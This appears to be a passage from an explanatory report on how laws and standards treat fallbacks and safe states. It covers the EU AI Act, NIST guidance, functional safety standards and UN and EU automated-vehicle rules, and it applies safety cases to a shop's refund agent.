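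A bigger problem for testing fallbacks is that the benchmark measures only whether the agent completed the task. If a hard rate limit makes a booking impossible, an agent that stops and hands over the case is marked as failing, just like one that books the wrong flight. The shop therefore needs to record which outcome each run reached.

### Stopping and fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, sets binding duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

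The Act does not define a safe state, set a time limit for reaching one, or mention actions already under way. If an employee stops the refund agent while a £40 refund is in the provider's queue, Article 14 does not make clear whether the system has halted in a safe state.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article doesn't require such plans. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The provider therefore has to commit to a figure, such as 1%, but the Act doesn't specify what figure is good enough.

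None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed their start dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028.

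The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the new law takes machinery, such as factory robots, out of the full high-risk regime, and that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles are at most a useful model for the shop.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

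In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Under one item, an organisation should demonstrate that its system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The framework also lists response times to failures among the things to measure. It does not specify what failing safely means for a particular system, or how much testing is enough to demonstrate it.

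Functional safety standards are more detailed. They too are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer makes them a condition.

| Standard | What engineers who follow it must do | What they must decide themselves |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general | Build safety functions that reach or maintain a safe state, each with a target failure rate | Which state is safe |
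| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | Look for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by low sun | How much remaining risk to accept |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the AI components and their data, and argue that the components meet them | The thresholds for a particular model |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics | What level of performance is sufficient |

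IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a safety function that runs only occasionally may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 times it is needed. 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 1%, which barely falls within that range. Test results alone would not satisfy the standard, because it also sets requirements for how engineers design and write the software. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest levels.

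ISO 21448 is closest to the problem of the classifier that labels a toaster "cat", because that classifier is working as built. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and engineers try to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. They can't measure that group directly because they can't list scenarios they don't know about, just as the shop can't list its unknown faults.

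### The rules for automated vehicles

Vehicle rules come closest to prescribing a fallback. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) has been in force since January 2021 and binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Under its original text, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds. It slows down within its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on its hazard lights. At that limit, a car travelling at 15 m/s stops in about 28 metres. Stopping in the lane can be dangerous if the traffic behind is fast.

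UN Regulation 185, a broader rule still in draft, would cover cars that perform the whole driving task. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that decide through their own lawmaking whether to adopt it.

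The draft requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and monitor their cars' performance on the road. A Japanese official explained that the rules rely more on these duties and on a safety case than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

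The rules are much less settled on what the car must do when it fails. The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for roughly what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. The car could stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, for example. The guidance isn't binding, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

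In April 2026, SAE found a gap in the reporting duty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft required a report when a car failed to reach the condition, but not when the car reached it by stopping in an unsafe place, a term the draft did not define. If that wording is final, a robotaxi that reaches the condition by stopping in front of a fire engine would not count as having failed under this item.

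Officials are working on some of these gaps. In papers submitted for an October meeting and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK points out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment. It also raises the possibility of new requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

The EU has binding rules for driverless cars, which it extended in March 2026 to cover cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h. A car must go directly to the minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage. If a brief positioning error makes it seem to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed its location, which prevents a false trigger. It may leave the minimal risk condition if a driver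 takes over. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests.

These rules are unusually clear about when a fallback starts and ends. But because of the word "recognised", they don't require a car to stop for damage it fails to detect. They also suit a slow car in a car park, where stopping rarely endangers anyone.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has begun to update its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may cover topics including remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until July 2027.

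### Safety cases

Many of these rules leave the safe state and the pass mark to the developer, who then has to justify the choice. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The same format works for the refund agent. Its main claim might be that a failure of the agent will not cost the shop or any customer more than a stated amount. Several smaller claims support it:

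- Every combination of signals leads to a named outcome. The evidence is the default rule and the tests of all ten rows.
- No refund exceeds the price paid. The evidence is the code of the payment tool and 3,000 test requests.
- Staff resolve handovers within four hours, even when the payment provider is down. The evidence is the load test and the drills.
- A retry never pays twice. The evidence is the provider's promise to honour idempotency keys.

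Writing the argument down exposes its assumptions. A reviewer might ask how long the provider remembers a key. If it does so for only 24 hours and the shop sometimes holds a refund over a weekend, a retry on Monday could pay the customer again. Three hundred one-minute tests would have been too short to find this problem.

The main objection to safety cases is that they can rationalise a decision already made. Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated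 the work as a paperwork exercise.

The objection is sound, but it is stronger against some safety cases than others. Evidence from a test that could have failed is harder to rationalise than a general assurance, especially if the shop fixed the pass mark beforehand. It also helps if someone outside the project has the job of attacking the argument and the power to delay the launch. The safety case should list the events that would overturn it. For example, the shop could commit to switching off automatic payments if it finds two double payments in a month. If the launch date was public before anyone began writing the safety case, and nobody can name a result that would have changed that date, reviewers should give the safety case very little weight.
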